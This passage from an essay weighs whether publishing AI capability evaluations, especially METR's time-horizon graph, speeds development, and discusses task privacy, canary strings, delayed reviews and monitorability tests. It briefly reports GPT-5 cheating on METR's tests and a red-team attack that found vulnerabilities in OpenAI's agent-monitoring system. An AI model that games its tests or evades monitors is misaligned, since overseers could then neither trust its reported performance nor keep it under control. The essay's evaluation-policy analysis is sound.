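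This part of the case is weaker in 2026. Christiano noted that the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, with less for areas that already get heavy investment. Agents lacked investment in 2023, but they are now among the industry's main products. Christiano also liked agents because they worked in steps that people could follow, and he thought they might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described many cases of GPT-5 cheating on its tests. One of Christiano's critics had predicted in 2023 that developers would train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead of relying on readable steps. The same critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so the main argument doesn't depend on agents being safe.

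Many safety researchers seem to have agreed. Before launching two calls for proposals on measuring language models, an Open Philanthropy staff member asked 47 relatively senior people working on AI risk whether funding this work would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive. One opponent, apparently Nate Soares, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared, and wanted hard limits on AI development instead. If he is right, better warnings are worth much less than Christiano assumed. In a later request for proposals on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy stressed that many companies and governments had made commitments that take effect at certain capability levels, and that these commitments depend on accurate tests.

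*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who had written one of METR's tasks, makes a more specific charge against METR. It argues that the time-horizon graph helps investors and AI companies more than the public. Its main evidence is Sequoia's endorsement, which the author thinks probably led to more venture funding. The essay also compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies invested to keep up with that trend, which helped make it come true, and the author fears AI companies will do the same with METR's trend.

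The funding effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the graph raised total AI investment by 0.1% for one year, and progress sped up in proportion, developers would save about nine hours, or less with diminishing returns. An effect ten times as large would save them up to four days. Since AI was already attracting enormous investment by then, I expect the effect of one graph was closer to the lower figure.

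A METR employee, speaking personally, gave a different reply, arguing that the graph mainly informs people outside the industry. AI companies already believe in systems that improve themselves and are trying to build them, but most of the public doesn't know this. The employee said that if the graph mainly sped up development, companies would be asking METR how to make models more agentic, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and companies would put targets in their roadmaps, such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The employee saw no sign of this. That is fair evidence about developers, though internal targets might not leak. It doesn't answer the point about investors, who can act on the graph without telling METR.

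### Precautions and their costs

METR keeps most of its tasks private. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy, from tasks that only METR has used to tasks with public solutions. Privacy makes the tasks harder to memorise, but METR can't be sure that nobody has leaked a task or published a similar one. Replacing a leaked task is also expensive. Rein said that timing people on HCAST cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that creating the tasks costs more.

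Private questions are harder for outsiders to correct. When OpenAI had engineers examine 138 difficult problems in SWE-bench Verified, they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Baack and colleagues report that outside reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, another popular test, found that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. Neither group could have found these errors without seeing the questions. Even the criticism that METR had only 14 tasks in the crucial range relied on METR's published descriptions. A compromise is to give a few independent reviewers access to the private tasks, though each added reviewer could leak them.

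OpenAI recommends protecting public tests with passwords and "canary strings", unique pieces of text that let developers find a test in their training data and remove it. These measures barely reduce outside scrutiny, because anyone can still read the questions. They work only if developers filter their data, and they don't stop anyone from making imitations of the test.

METR has also tried to discourage competition by the way it presents its results. It doesn't publish a leaderboard, and it chose not to colour-code the models on its graph by company. Readers lose very little from this, but journalists and investors can easily redraw the graph.

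Delaying results would make them less useful to competitors, but also to everyone else. The METR employee listed less frequent publication among the more drastic options and didn't find it appealing. Outside reviews can come late even without a deliberate delay. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5, so for at least seven weeks readers had Anthropic's account without METR's assessment. Because models improve quickly, a warning that arrives a few months late may describe a system the company has already replaced.

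Evaluators can also withhold how they got a model to perform. Readers then can't tell whether a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities means that the model is weak or that the evaluators failed to bring out its abilities. In 2023 ARC Evals published a description of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has since run most of its time-horizon tests with a public agent program, which makes its methods easier to check.

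Evaluators can also test something that would be good for developers to improve. *Measuring is not enough anymore* praises METR's work on monitorability, which measures how easily people can oversee an AI system. METR also reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer that competes to do well on such tests ends up with better monitoring. But these tests can't replace measurements of capability, because a government that wants to know whether AI systems can do AI research still needs somebody to test that.
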